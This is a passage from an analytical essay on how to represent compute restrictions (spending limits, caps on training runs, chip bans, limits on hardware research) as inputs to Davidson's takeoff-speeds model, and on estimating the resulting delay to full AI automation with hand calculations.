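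The narrower gap follows from the lower requirement. With a gap of four OOMs, AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks at 3e25 FLOP, only ten times the largest run of 2022, whereas with a gap of two it would need 3e27 (hand calculations). Kokotajlo reports that with his settings AI automates 4% of AI research and development tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and that a "singularity" follows in mid-2028. He doesn't give a date for full automation as Davidson defines it or say how long the final transition takes, so his result doesn't fit neatly into the table above.

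Kokotajlo noted that the result matched a story he had written almost two years earlier about the coming years. This isn't much of a test, since he wrote the story with Bio Anchors and the same 3e29 requirement in mind. His settings are more useful for showing how far the baseline moves. A chip cap starting in 2030 would have more than a decade to work in the best-guess run, but in Kokotajlo's run it would start after the event it was meant to delay.

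### The 2023 defaults and what has happened since

Spending on compute has grown much faster since 2023 than Davidson assumed. Even after wake-up, his default is for spending to double about every three years, or grow about 25% a year. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies' planned capital spending is 77% above the $410 billion of 2025. At that pace, spending doubles in about 15 months (a hand calculation).

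This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The capital spending figures cover only four companies and one year, and they include buildings and power supply as well as chips. Any part of the increase that came from higher chip prices shouldn't count, since the FTM in effect counts chips. Still, only very large corrections would bring 77% down to 25%.

Using a figure for compute itself avoids the problem of prices. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, in line with Epoch's estimates. In the FTM, default growth in spending and FLOP/$ after wake-up together raises the world's AI compute about 1.6-fold a year. Over three years, compute would grow about 18-fold at METR's rate and about 4-fold at the FTM's (hand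 calculations). METR's number is an assumption in another model and may not cover the same chips, but a difference in definitions would not easily explain so wide a gap.

The default for algorithms appears to be further off. Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that the efficiency of algorithms for training AGI doubles every 2.5 years, although most measurements available to him suggested a doubling every one to two years. By early 2025, Epoch estimated a threefold improvement every year, which means a doubling in under eight months (a hand calculation). In the FTM's main Monte Carlo, the median doubling time for software is 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away, and 0.2 years when it is one year away. Taken literally, Epoch's estimate would place the world less than two years from full automation on this timeline.

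It's much more likely that the default starts too low, or that progress on the tasks researchers can measure overstates progress towards AGI. Davidson gave the second possibility as his reason for using a slower rate, and measurements of faster progress don't refute it. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he estimated that a more aggressive assumption about software would bring AGI forward by two to five years and also make takeoff faster.

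The largest training run now uses far more compute than the 3e24 FLOP from which Davidson started the model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably took about ten times that amount. In early 2025, Epoch estimated that the physical compute used in the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Fourfold annual growth since GPT-4's release would put the largest run of October 2026 at around 4e27 FLOP. The model's default growth rates would put it at only about 5e26 FLOP, even if wake-up had happened as early as July 2022. Both figures are hand calculations, and the first is an extrapolation rather than an estimate of any actual run.

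In the main Monte Carlo, the median wake-up date is mid-2036, but investors have behaved as if wake-up came more than ten years earlier. Either AI reached the model's wake-up threshold sooner than in the median run, or investors increased spending before AI reached it. The first explanation would be a reason to lower the requirement or widen the gap, and the second would be a reason to raise only the growth of spending before wake-up.

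### When the default is itself a restriction

If spending really does outrun the default, the default run no longer shows a world without restrictions. Growth of 25% from the four companies' $410 billion would have given about $510 billion in 2026, roughly 30% less than they planned to spend. A law that held them to the default path would therefore have cut their spending by almost a third in its first year. If both growth rates lasted until 2028, the law would leave them with about a third of the spending they would otherwise have had. (These are hand calculations, and the second is an illustration, not a forecast.)

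In the playground, such a law would appear to cause no delay, because spending would grow at the same rate in both runs. A looser law that let spending grow by 50% a year would produce a negative delay, because the "restricted" run would have more compute than the unrestricted one and reach full automation first. The model would calculate both delays correctly, but from a baseline that no longer describes what companies would do without restrictions.

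Raising spending growth in the baseline corrects this, but it doesn't make every restriction look more severe. In a faster baseline, a given cap removes more compute each year. But full automation also arrives sooner, so a cap with a fixed starting date has less time to work, and faster growth makes up a lost OOM sooner. The net effect depends on the restriction, so each restriction is worth running against two baselines. The first can keep Davidson's best-guess inputs, which others can reproduce. The second should use current growth rates for spending and algorithms, with a stated view on whether those rates also change the AGI training requirement.

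## Turning a restriction into model inputs

Users of the playground enter growth rates, research returns and limits. To simulate a law or treaty, they have to work out which of these inputs it would change and by how much, and leave the rest at their baseline values. Several inputs can seem right for a given restriction, but some of them have no effect on the result.

The *Takeoff speeds report* has Davidson's best guesses for the inputs that matter most here, with rough ranges:

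| Input | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of world spending on compute | 22% | 10% to 40% |
| Growth of the training share | 75% or 110% | 55% to 450% |
| Growth of human spending on hardware research | 17% | 8% to 35% |
| Returns to hardware research (r) | 5.2 | 4.3 to 7.1, depending on the years of data |

The growth rates are instantaneous and apply after wake-up. Davidson also published a list of conservative and aggressive values for the simulations, which may differ from these ranges. Anyone who calls a setting "conservative" should take it from that list and copy the defaults from the playground on the day of the run.

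Davidson's conservative scenarios are poor substitutes for a restricted run, because "conservative" refers to a slower takeoff and those scenarios change many inputs at once. A wide effective FLOP gap, for example, counts as conservative even though it brings AGI forward. Davidson's low value for spending growth describes an unrestricted world that makes chips as fast as it can but finds this harder than expected. That value may still be useful if the user can say which law would produce it.

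### Lower spending

In the model, a treaty that limits everyone's spending on chips corresponds to a lower growth rate of world spending on compute. If the treaty lets this spending grow by 10% a year, the instantaneous rate is 9.5%, and after ten years spending would be 2.6 times its starting level instead of 9 times (hand calculations).

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, spending on the largest training run rises both because developers spend a larger fraction of world output on it and because world output grows. World output normally grows by about 3% a year, so a 22% rise in spending corresponds to a 19% rise in the fraction. If the playground's input is the growth of the fraction rather than total spending, the treaty should be entered as 6.5% and a complete freeze on spending as −3% (hand calculations).

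Even then, spending wouldn't stay frozen, because under the same entry it rises as AI speeds up world growth, regardless of the treaty's limit. In the graphs, the restricted spending curve would bend upwards late in the run, and the calculated delay would probably be too short.

A law might instead limit the size of training runs and let companies buy as many chips as they like. The inputs for this are the growth rate of the training share and the maximum share. The published figures for the growth rate conflict. Open Philanthropy's summary equates tripling each year with a rate of 72%, but that rate only about doubles the share, and tripling it takes 110% (hand calculations, assuming continuous compounding).

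An unrestricted simulation can show which value the playground uses. In the first year after wake-up, while the share is still below its maximum, spending on the largest training run should grow about 2.6-fold at the lower rate and about 3.7-fold at the higher one. These hand calculations include the 22% growth of world spending.

The training share also fits badly with how lawmakers tend to write such limits. A law might forbid any run above a fixed number of FLOP, whereas the share is a fraction of a growing total. With spending growing at 22% a year and FLOP/$ at 23%, a constant share would let the largest run grow tenfold in about five years (a hand calculation). The ceiling on the share would have to fall every year to represent the law.

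### Ceilings that do not bind

Lowering a ceiling has no effect if the unrestricted simulation never reaches it. The FTM has two 10% ceilings, one on world spending as a fraction of world output and one on the training share. Only the ceiling on world spending is irrelevant, even though AGI typically arrives before the largest training run reaches the maximum set by the two ceilings together.

When Davidson wrote the report, he put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion a year and world output at $85 trillion. A ceiling of a tenth of world output was 425 times the chip market. At the FTM's post-wake-up rate, with world output growing by 3% a year, spending would take about 32 years to reach that ceiling. Halving the ceiling to 5% would shorten this to about 28 years. The ceiling would have to be below about 0.16% of world output to have any effect within ten years. These hand calculations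 leave out AI's effect on growth.

They also start from the 2022 market. The $725 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026 is about 0.9% of the world output Davidson used (a hand calculation), although it includes much besides chips. A user who wants a realistic ceiling has to update the starting level of spending first, or simulated spending will take years to reach today's level.

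Unlike the ceiling on world spending, the ceiling on the training share is reached within a few years of wake-up in the FTM. At a rate of 75%, the share takes about three years to rise tenfold and about six to rise a hundredfold (hand calculations). After that, a ceiling of 1% instead of 10% would cut the largest run to a tenth of its size, with world compute unchanged. A user who wants to restrict training runs should therefore lower the ceiling on the share, not the one on world spending.

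A ceiling with no effect is easy to spot because the restricted and unrestricted runs have identical dates for every milestone. The playground might round its dates, so comparing the graphs also helps. A wrong default is harder to notice. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the ceiling on world spending as 10%, but the next sentence includes the question "Why 30%?", and a footnote derives a limit of 3% of world output for the largest run. Both the 30% and the 3% are probably left over from an older version. Someone who copied the 30% would set the baseline's ceiling three times too high and, for the reasons above, might never find out.

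### Changes that wait for wake-up

The default rates in the table take effect only at wake-up. In the main Monte Carlo, the median wake-up is in mid-2036. If a user tried to simulate a spending limit from 2027 by changing only the growth of spending after wake-up, the limit would start about nine years late.

To restrict the earlier years, the user also has to change the rates that apply before wake-up. But those rates apply from the first year of the simulation, so lowering them would also restrict 2022 to 2026, before the supposed law existed. Limiting the growth of the training share would have no effect from 2030 until wake-up, because Davidson's FTM already keeps the share constant in those years, with training runs growing only as fast as the world's compute.

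Raising the wake-up threshold, which is itself an input, is a crude way to simulate a broad restriction on investment. With the best-guess inputs, AI can do 1% of cognitive tasks at about 1e30 effective FLOP and 20% at 1e32. By a hand calculation, raising the threshold from 6% to 20% would keep investment growing at its slower, pre-wake-up rate until training runs had grown by up to another two orders of magnitude. This would hold back research on algorithms as well as spending on chips, so it simulates a general moratorium on the AI boom better than a restriction on compute. It would also lift the moratorium at an odd time, when AI reached a certain level of ability.

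### Slower hardware progress

The obvious input for a limit on hardware research budgets is the growth rate of human spending on that research. A user could lower it from 17% to 5%, roughly its rate before wake-up. The *Takeoff speeds report* is again inconsistent about the earlier rate. One footnote gives 7% growth in the number of hardware researchers before wake-up, while the main text gives 4% or 5% growth in spending. To simulate no increase in the growth rate after wake-up, a user would need to use whichever pre-wake-up figure the baseline uses.

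The input for human research spending covers people and their equipment but not AI systems that do research. If AI does a quarter of the cognitive tasks in hardware research and effective compute grows by 100% a year, Davidson's simpler formula, which ignores the strong bottlenecks, gives total research input growth of about 31% a year. AI accounts for 17.5 percentage points of that. If a law froze all human budgets, research input would therefore still grow by 17.5% a year, slightly faster than human budgets normally grow after wake-up (hand calculations). To simulate a law that covers all hardware research, the user would also have to limit the compute available to AI systems doing chip research.

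The model's research budget also covers more than most laws would. Davidson uses about $80 billion for 2022, the spending of the whole semiconductor industry. He guesses that research specifically on AI chips came to a few billion. If "a few" means four, a law covering only that research would affect about 5% of the model's budget (a hand calculation). But Davidson thinks AI-specific research probably matters more over short periods, when designers can still adapt existing technology to AI. If he's right, cutting the model's budget by 5% would understate such a law's effect in its first years.

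Lowering r, the returns to hardware research, also slows the growth of FLOP/$, but r describes how hard it is to find better designs, which a government can't change by cutting budgets. If cumulative spending grows by 5% a year, lowering r from 5.2 to 4.3 cuts the growth of FLOP/$ from 26% to 21.5% in the first year (a hand calculation), while a budget cut takes years to have an effect of that size. Changing r is useful for testing whether a result depends on Davidson's estimate, in which case the user should change it in both runs.

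The limit on FLOP/$ more plausibly represents a policy. It can stand in for a ban on chips above a certain performance, because Davidson treats FLOP/$ as operations per chip. The match is imperfect because progress in the FTM slows well before FLOP/$ reaches its limit, whereas under a real ban designers could improve chips at full speed until they reached the legal maximum. They might then also sell more of the permitted chips at a lower price, which the model can't represent.

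The model's optional lag between designing a chip and making it might represent a restriction on new chip factories or manufacturing equipment. The lag's effect depends on how fast designs improve. In the main Monte Carlo, the median doubling time of FLOP/$ is 2.7 years when full automation is five years away and 1.2 years when it is two years away. A one-year lag would lower the FLOP/$ of new chips by about 23% at the first pace and about 44% at the second (hand calculations). The lag doesn't reduce the number of chips, so simulating a law that also stopped companies from expanding their factories would require lower spending growth as well.

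### A cap on chips

None of the inputs Davidson describes sets a maximum for the world's computing power. The closest is the growth of world spending on chips, since this spending is in effect a measure of how many chips are made. Setting this growth to zero means the world makes the same number of chips every year.

Freezing annual chip production would greatly slow the growth of the world's computing power but would not cap it, because each year's chips add to the existing stock and newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Suppose the world starts with two years' worth of production, FLOP/$ grows at 23% a year, and no chips wear out. After ten years of frozen production, the world would have about 20 times as much computing power as at the start. If production instead grew at the default 22% a year, it would have about 100 times as much (hand calculations).

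Setting the limit on FLOP/$ to its present level stops chips from improving, but production continues, so the stock would still be six times as large after ten years (a hand calculation under the same assumptions). A single entry can come closer to a cap on the stock if the playground accepts steep negative growth rates. If spending fell at an instantaneous rate of 100% a year, all future purchases together would add only about 65% to the starting compute, even with FLOP/$ growing at 23% (also a hand calculation). Computing power would then stay nearly flat, but this would poorly describe any law that allows companies to replace worn-out chips.

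This table matches each restriction with the inputs that come closest to it:

| Restriction | Input to change | What the change leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on world spending | Growth of world spending, before and after wake-up | Research budgets for chips and algorithms; the training share |
| Limit on training runs | Ceiling on the training share, and its growth | The number of chips; compute for running AI |
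| Limit on hardware research budgets | Growth of human spending on hardware research | AI systems that do hardware research; the number of chips |
| Ban on chips above a given performance | Limit on FLOP/$ | The number of chips |
| Slower introduction of new designs | Lag between design and production | The number of chips; existing chips |
| Fixed yearly production of chips | Zero growth of world spending | Better chips; growth of the stock |
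| Cap on total computing power | No single input; zero growth of spending plus a limit on FLOP/$ comes nearest | Growth of the stock from continued production |

"Untouched" refers to the inputs. The FTM still calculates the indirect effects on research without further changes.

### What the inputs cannot express

The FTM has one world economy, one stock of chips and one largest training run, so it can't apply a restriction to a single country or company and then let the others catch up. A user could approximate the result by lowering the ceiling on the training share. If a restriction stopped everyone except a country with 15% of the world's compute, that country could reach a share of 5% by using all of its compute for four months (a hand calculation). This setting would still let the restricted countries run AI and do research as before, and it doesn't account for how good the remaining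 country is at training AI.

The model has no input for evasion either, but users can allow for it roughly. Suppose a law freezes yearly chip purchases that would otherwise grow at 22%, and a tenth of the forbidden chips get through anyway. After ten years, purchases would be 1.8 times their starting level, so entering 5.9% growth would be more accurate than entering zero (hand calculations). This treats smuggled chips as being as useful as legal ones for a big training run, which they probably aren't, since a large data centre is harder to hide than a few boxes of processors.

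A developer could also switch to chips that the law doesn't cover. Drew Lohn's estimate of 2e28 FLOP a year covered discrete graphics processors, and adding integrated ones doubles it. Including the slower processors in phones and other devices raises the total to about 2e29, although Davidson warns that these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A law on discrete graphics processors would miss about nine tenths of the world's computing power (a hand calculation), though most of that would be awkward to use for training. The FTM can't represent companies switching to other chips because it doesn't distinguish AI compute from other compute, which Davidson considers a weakness.

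Start and end dates are a more basic problem, because the rates Davidson describes change at wake-up, not on a fixed date. Averaging a temporary restriction over a longer period gives the right level of spending at the end but the wrong path. For example, steady growth at 11% leads to the same yearly spending after ten years as a five-year freeze followed by five years of growth at 22%, but the world would buy about 29% more chips over the decade (a hand calculation). Averaging would therefore tend to understate the delay.

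A restriction that reduced AI companies' income would leave them less to spend on the next round of chips, but in the FTM, investment doesn't depend on profits. Epoch AI's later model, described in *GATE* (2025), simulates capital investment and the division of compute between training and running AI. Greenblatt reviewed that model in *Comments from Ryan* and judged that it shows better than earlier models, including Davidson's, how income from AI pays for new chip factories.

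To model the rest, a user would have to edit Epoch AI's public code. For a start date, the growth rate has to depend on the year as well as on wake-up. For a cap on computing power, the code has to limit the stock to the legal maximum at every timestep. The user also has to decide what happens to money that can no longer buy chips, since it might go into research on algorithms. These changes look modest. Separating AI chips from other chips would take more work, and adding a second country would mean giving each country its own chips, spending and training runs, and setting a rule for how algorithms spread between them.

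The first test of any change to the code is to set the cap too high to have any effect, or the start date after the simulation ends. The edited code should then reproduce the original results exactly. If it doesn't, part of any delay it calculates will come from the editing rather than the restriction.

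## Calculating the delay to full automation

Readers can roughly estimate the delay by hand before opening the playground. The method is to take the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run, subtract the growth that the restriction stops, and calculate how long the remaining distance to full automation takes at the reduced rate. This ignores AI's help with research. The estimate is also a check on the simulation, because a simulated delay several times longer or shorter needs explaining.

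Once the training share has stopped rising, Davidson's rounded speed is 0.4 OOMs a year, so each OOM takes 2.5 years. World spending on compute grows at 22% a year, which accounts for 0.096 OOMs of this, and software grows at 31%, which accounts for 0.135. The remaining 0.17 or so must come from FLOP/$. These are hand calculations for permanent restrictions:

| What the restriction stops | Growth left (OOMs a year) | Years per OOM | Delay over 4 OOMs | Delay over 8 OOMs |
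|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 2.5 | none | none |
| Growth of world spending | 0.30 | 3.3 | 3 years | 6 years |
| Growth of FLOP/$ | 0.23 | 4.3 | 7 years | 15 years |
| Both, so that only software improves | 0.135 | 7.4 | 20 years | 39 years |

Four OOMs is the effective FLOP gap, so the four-OOM column applies to a restriction that begins when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. Eight OOMs is roughly the distance from today's largest runs to the best-guess requirement of 1e36 effective FLOP. An extrapolation from GPT-4 gives about 4e27 physical FLOP for the largest run of October 2026. By hand calculation, that is about 2e28 effective FLOP if algorithms have improved at Davidson's default rate since 2020.

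The row for FLOP/$ describes a ban on better chips. A limit on hardware research budgets would delay full automation much less, because its effect builds up slowly. Suppose full automation would come ten years after wake-up, and a government holds the growth of these budgets at 5% instead of 17% from wake-up onwards. After those ten years, FLOP/$ is 5.5 times (0.74 OOMs) lower than it would have been, which delays full automation by about two years. If full automation would come five years after wake-up, the delay is about six months (hand calculations).

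### What the arithmetic leaves out

The value rounded to 0.4 changes over time. At wake-up, the three growth rates add up to only 76% a year, or 0.33 OOMs, and stopping the growth of spending delays full automation by 1.2 years per OOM instead of 0.8. Ten years later, FLOP/$ improves much faster, and the delay falls to about half a year per OOM (hand calculations). The table therefore understates the delay from an early restriction and overstates the delay from a late one.

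The six-year estimate also assumes that developers have no room left to raise the training share. Davidson expected one to three OOMs of room if AI reaches the 20% mark before 2030. Developers could use that room with or without a spending limit, so the limit would slow fewer OOMs of growth. By a hand calculation, subtracting one to three OOMs from the eight reduces the delay from stopping spending growth to between four and five and a half years.

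The spending row overstates the effect of a law that only freezes yearly purchases, because the stock of chips would keep growing. After ten years of such a freeze, the world would have about a fifth of the compute it would have had otherwise, whereas the arithmetic implies about a ninth (hand calculations).

The software row is biased in the opposite direction and understates the delay. Crossing four OOMs with better algorithms alone takes almost 30 years, and the calculation assumes that spending on software research grows by 25% a year over that time, or about 1,700-fold in total. Starting from $10 billion, the low end of Davidson's guess, spending would reach $17 trillion a year, a fifth of world output when he wrote (hand calculations). Budgets would stop growing that fast long before then. Algorithms might also get close to their ceiling in the FTM. Without help from AI, the delay would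 be well over 20 years.

AI's help can lengthen or shorten the delay. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's summary has a toy model in which the speed of progress is inversely proportional to the remaining distance, so it has doubled when half the distance is left and quadrupled when a quarter is left. The whole journey then takes half as long as it would at the starting speed. Suppose it takes 20 years without AI's help and 10 with it. Stopping the growth of spending removes 24% of the speed, which makes either journey about 31% longer, adding six years to the 20-year journey and three to the 10-year one (hand calculations).

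This assumes that AI's help multiplies the growth that remains under the restriction. In the FTM, a shortage of chips also weakens the help itself, which lengthens the delay again, by an amount that only a simulation can show. The FTM may also exaggerate the help by leaving out deployment lags, although Davidson doesn't expect long lags in AI research or chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no distrustful customers.

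### The nearest published results

Nobody appears to have published an FTM run that simulates a compute restriction. The closest evidence is Davidson's explanation of why the FTM gives earlier dates than Bio Anchors. In Open Philanthropy's summary, he attributes about two years of the difference to faster growth in spending on the largest training run, and about six years to AI systems short of AGI, which speed up research and grow the economy.

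The two-year delay comes from comparing two spending paths. In Bio Anchors, spending on the largest training run grows at only 3% a year once it reaches about $200 billion. In the FTM, it keeps growing at about 22% a year until it reaches 1% of world output. So if a treaty held developers to the Bio Anchors path instead of the FTM path, full automation should come about two years later.

That would be a very loose treaty. It would let a single training run cost 20,000 times as much as PaLM did (a hand calculation) and would make a difference only in the last stretch before AGI. A limit at today's level of spending would be in effect for much longer, so two years is probably too low an estimate of the delay from the kind of restriction people usually have in mind.

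The six years are harder to translate into a delay. A restriction would add all six only if it kept AI out of research and the rest of the economy until the end, but limits on chips would mostly make AI's help arrive later. The two figures also don't simply add up to eight, since the FTM's best-guess date is only six years earlier than that of Bio Anchors. This is partly because AGI is one OOM harder to reach than transformative AI, which adds about 2.5 years in the simple arithmetic. Davidson mentions that the FTM also has other factors that slow progress.

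Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* argues that Davidson's dates are too early. It estimates that a sudden loss of chips from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would set AI back by 20 months, the time another firm would need to catch up with TSMC. This is a judgement about the chip industry, and the FTM could give a different delay. By a simple hand calculation, 20 months without more or better chips would lose only 0.44 OOMs, because algorithms keep improving, and the world would make that up in about 13 months. The delay would reach the full 20 months only if software progress also stalled or the damage lasted longer than the catching up.

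Kannegieter also published a playground result in which only one input changed, as simulating a restriction would require. The input was the parallelisation penalty, an exponent that determines how much extra research effort helps. At the default of 0.7, doubling the effort in a year gives about 62% more progress, while at 0.1 it gives about 7% (hand calculations). Changing the penalty from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045. A delay of only five years is a little surprising, given how little extra effort helps at 0.1.

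### Why spending ranks low

Davidson ranked the FTM's inputs by how much they affect the length of the final transition. He moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value and held the others fixed. The seven that matter most, in order, are:

1. The AGI training requirement.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The parallelisation penalty.
4. The returns to software research, r.
5. How much easier it is to automate research than the rest of the economy.
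6. How strongly the tasks that AI can't do hold back research.
7. How far longer thinking can replace a bigger training run.

The list doesn't include spending on chips or the growth of hardware research. Restricting them could still delay the transition's start and end equally, which would leave its length unchanged.

The ranges that Davidson considers plausible also matter. His range for software returns allows far bigger differences than his ranges for spending, as these hand calculations show. They use the values in the *Takeoff speeds report*, which may not match those in the simulations exactly, and they leave out AI's help:

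| Input | Low value | High value | Size of the largest run after five years, high value compared with low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.8 | 5 | about 190 times |
| Growth of world spending on compute | 10% | 40% | 4.5 times |
| Growth of human spending on hardware research | 8% | 35% | 3.7 times |
| Growth of the training share | 55% | 450% | the same, if there is room for one OOM |

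The training share makes no difference after five years because, even at the slow rate, it grows by the one available OOM in a little over four years. Hardware research budgets range widely, but FLOP/$ responds to them too slowly for this to matter much within five years.

A ranking by the date of full automation could look different. Several published results at least show how far individual changes move that date:

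| Change | Shift in full automation |
|---|---|
| AGI requirement of 1e33 instead of 1e36, with a gap of 3 OOMs instead of 4 | 6 years earlier |
| Help from AI systems short of AGI, compared with Bio Anchors | about 6 years earlier |
| Longer thinking allowed to replace bigger training runs | about 5 years earlier |
| Parallelisation penalty of 0.1 instead of 0.7 | 5 years later |
| Software returns of 2.5 instead of 1.25 | about 3 years earlier |
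| Faster growth of spending on the largest run, compared with Bio Anchors | about 2 years earlier |

Spending again has the smallest effect, but the changes being compared aren't equally large. Lowering the AGI requirement by a factor of a thousand is a drastic change, while the two spending paths differ only once training runs are enormously expensive. Still, the table suggests that a wrong guess about algorithms or the AGI requirement could easily shift the date by more than a moderate restriction does.

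Davidson also thinks that avoiding AGI until 2060, 16 years after the best-guess date, probably takes both a high AGI training requirement and a narrow effective FLOP gap, since a wide gap would bring earlier help from AI. He allows for exceptions, such as poor returns to research or research budgets that stop growing faster than the economy. He wasn't considering compute restrictions, but a severe enough one would stop research budgets from outgrowing the economy and also hold back the early AI systems.

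### When the same restriction costs more

If a restriction slows growth for as long as it lasts, the delay is longer when effective compute has further to grow. Starting from 1e28 effective FLOP, stopping the growth of spending delays full automation by about one year if the AGI requirement is 3e29, by six if it is 1e36 and by almost nine if it is 1e39 (hand calculations). With the lowest requirement, there might be almost no delay, because developers might cover the remaining 1.5 OOMs by putting more of the world's existing chips into one training run.

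So people who think AGI is close should expect a shorter delay from limits on spending growth than people who think it is far off. For a longer delay, they would need a restriction that takes effect immediately, such as a cap on the size of training runs.

Higher software returns (r) shorten the delay, because chips matter less when algorithms contribute a larger share of the growth, and missing compute takes less time to make up. With r at 2.5 instead of 1.25, algorithms improve by about 0.27 OOMs a year, and the largest training run grows by 0.54 OOMs a year instead of 0.4. Stopping the growth of spending then delays full automation by 0.4 years per OOM, half as long as with r at 1.25. With r at 0.8, the delay is about 1.1 years per OOM (hand calculations).

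This reasoning treats better algorithms as equally valuable at every scale. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer argues that they help more in larger training runs. The reviewer cites Droppo and Elibol's comparison of two neural network designs, LSTMs and the transformers that largely replaced them. A transformer matched an LSTM that had more training compute, and this advantage grew with the 0.18th power of the compute. The reviewer calculates that, between runs of 1e24 and 1e36 FLOP, the advantage from this one design change would grow by a factor of about 150, which Davidson's method misses.

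If that is right, a shortage of chips also makes new algorithms less valuable. Cutting a training run's compute to a tenth would reduce the better design's advantage by a factor of 1.5, so effective compute would fall to a fifteenth (a hand calculation). The FTM would then underestimate the delay. But one design change is weak evidence, and other improvements may not follow the same pattern.

The reviewer also gives a reason to expect a shorter delay. Researchers can often test a new design on small training runs and predict reasonably well how it will perform on big ones. The compute these tests need may not grow even as the largest runs do. If so, restrictions that leave moderate amounts of compute available would slow algorithmic progress less than the FTM's treatment of experiments implies.

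### Longer thinking instead of bigger training runs

OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best one improved a model's results as much as making the model 30 times bigger. Open Philanthropy's summary gives an example where an AI lab's largest training run is 1e34 FLOP, a hundred times too small for AGI. The lab then uses as much compute as 100 billion AGIs would need and gets the output of perhaps 1 billion AGIs.

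In the FTM, this exchange saves about five years, which fits the simple arithmetic for a training run two OOMs smaller. It also shortens the delay that a restriction causes, because fewer OOMs remain. By a hand calculation, stopping the growth of spending delays full automation by a little under five years when six OOMs remain, compared with six years when eight remain.

Developers would let their AI think for longer with or without a limit on training runs, so this exchange may not offset the limit. Suppose a law keeps the largest run ten times smaller than it would have been. If developers would have used longer thinking as far as it will go even without the law, they can't use more of it to compensate, and the smaller run causes its full delay. How far the exchange can go is uncertain. Davidson thinks the evidence supports a few OOMs and that in theory it might continue almost indefinitely,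 while the reviewer's own analysis stops at about three.

The exchange was off in the model when the reviewer commented. The reviewer wanted it on because the results are very sensitive to it and developers would almost certainly use it. Anyone who simulates a limit on training runs should report whether the exchange is on and the maximum number of OOMs it allows.

### Why chips for running AI matter little

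The exchange works in the FTM because there is far more compute for running AI than anyone needs. A hand calculation reproduces Davidson's figure of about 10 trillion copies when somebody trains the first AGI. Training with 1e36 FLOP over four months takes about 1e29 FLOP a second, and one AGI needs 1e16 FLOP a second, so the chips from the training run alone could run about 10 trillion copies.

That is more than a thousand AGIs for every person alive. If a law removed 99.9% of the chips for running AI but didn't affect the training run, there would still be 10 billion copies. Davidson estimates that tens of thousands of people work on software for the most advanced AI. He finds that the supply of chips for running AI is rarely a bottleneck, and that accounting for it usually changes his results by less than a year. So in the FTM, restricting everyday use of AI hardly delays full automation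 unless it also reduces the compute for training or experiments.

Three things could change this conclusion:

- **A low AGI requirement.** At 3e29 FLOP, the training chips could run only about 3 million AGIs. Removing 99.9% of them would leave about 3,000, fewer than the number of human researchers (hand calculations).
- **Longer thinking.** In the example with the 1e34 run, each AGI's worth of output takes a hundred times the usual compute, which uses up much of the surplus.
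- **Higher prices.** In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates that renting enough chips to match a human brain costs about $10 an hour. If scarcity raised rents tenfold, it would cost $100, and firms would have less reason to automate many jobs. The FTM leaves out such price rises.

### Changing one input at a time

A restricted run normally differs from its baseline in one or a few inputs, with everything else at its default. The reviewer objects that this can give a misleading measure of sensitivity, because an input may matter a lot when the others are at their defaults and much less when they aren't. The reviewer suggests averaging each input's effect over many values of the others, and testing inputs in pairs.

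The delay from changing the parallelisation penalty depends on the model's other settings. With the best-guess settings, the change delayed full automation by five years. A commenter repeated the run and got a delay of three years with their own preferred settings and two with the aggressive ones, where full automation comes in 2027 without the change. Kannegieter agreed that the five-year figure should have been qualified with the words "under 'Best Guess' parameters" and noted that the delay is even longer with the conservative settings.

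Another problem with that run is that it changes the penalty's exponent but keeps the old r. The historical data used to estimate r determine only the product of r and the exponent, so according to the *Takeoff speeds report*, anyone who changes the exponent should change r to compensate. The forecast then stays exactly the same if spending grows at a steady rate, and progress takes longer to respond if spending speeds up. Without that adjustment, the run no longer matches the historical data, so five years is probably an overestimate.

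A compute restriction is different, since a law can change one thing and leave the rest of the world as it was, and lowering the growth of spending doesn't contradict any past data. The reviewer's objection then applies only to the choice of background inputs. The delay from stopping spending growth ranges from 0.4 to 1.1 years per OOM depending on software returns alone, so a delay calculated with the best-guess inputs is one value from a wide range. Repeating the pair of runs with low and high software returns, and again with low and high AGI requirements, would show much of that range with a few extra runs.

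### Why slow investment isn't a restriction

Some of the 10,000 Monte Carlo draws have slow growth in spending on chips, but comparing their dates with those of the other draws does not isolate the effect of a spending limit. Because Davidson correlated the inputs, these draws also tend to have slow growth in research spending and a higher AGI requirement.

An invented example shows how much this can distort the answer. Take a distance of four OOMs and the 2.5 years per OOM from the simple arithmetic, so that the unrestricted run takes ten years. Each row adds one difference to the row before, using the low ends of Davidson's ranges for growth (hand calculations):

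| Difference from the unrestricted run | Apparent delay |
|---|---|
| Spending on chips grows at 10% instead of 22% | 1.5 years |
| Spending on hardware research also grows at 8% instead of 17%, and on software research at 15% instead of 25% | 6 years |
| The AGI requirement is also one OOM higher | 10 years |

A spending limit would account for only the 1.5 years. The distortion would be smaller with a real group of slow draws, which wouldn't be at the bottom of every range. A high AGI requirement also tends to come with a wider effective FLOP gap, which would offset part of the apparent delay.

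The reviewer also proposed calculating the correlation between each input and the date of full automation across all the draws, but noted that this wouldn't measure cause and effect. There is also a practical problem, because more than a tenth of the draws don't reach full automation by 2100, and draws with slow investment are probably overrepresented among them. The average delay then depends on what date the user assigns to the unfinished runs. Running each draw with and without the spending limit still doesn't give a delay for these runs, so the user would have to report how many there were.

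## Whether the final transition gets longer or shorter

A restriction in force during the final transition usually makes it longer. One that ends before the transition starts may leave its length unchanged or even shorten it, depending on what the restriction held back. Hand calculations can show both effects using the simplified model from a footnote in Open Philanthropy's summary. In that model, the speed of progress is inversely proportional to the remaining distance.

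### A simple model of accelerating progress

In Davidson's simulations, AI's help with research shortens the time from 20% to full automation by a factor of about 2.5, and the simplified model gives the same factor.

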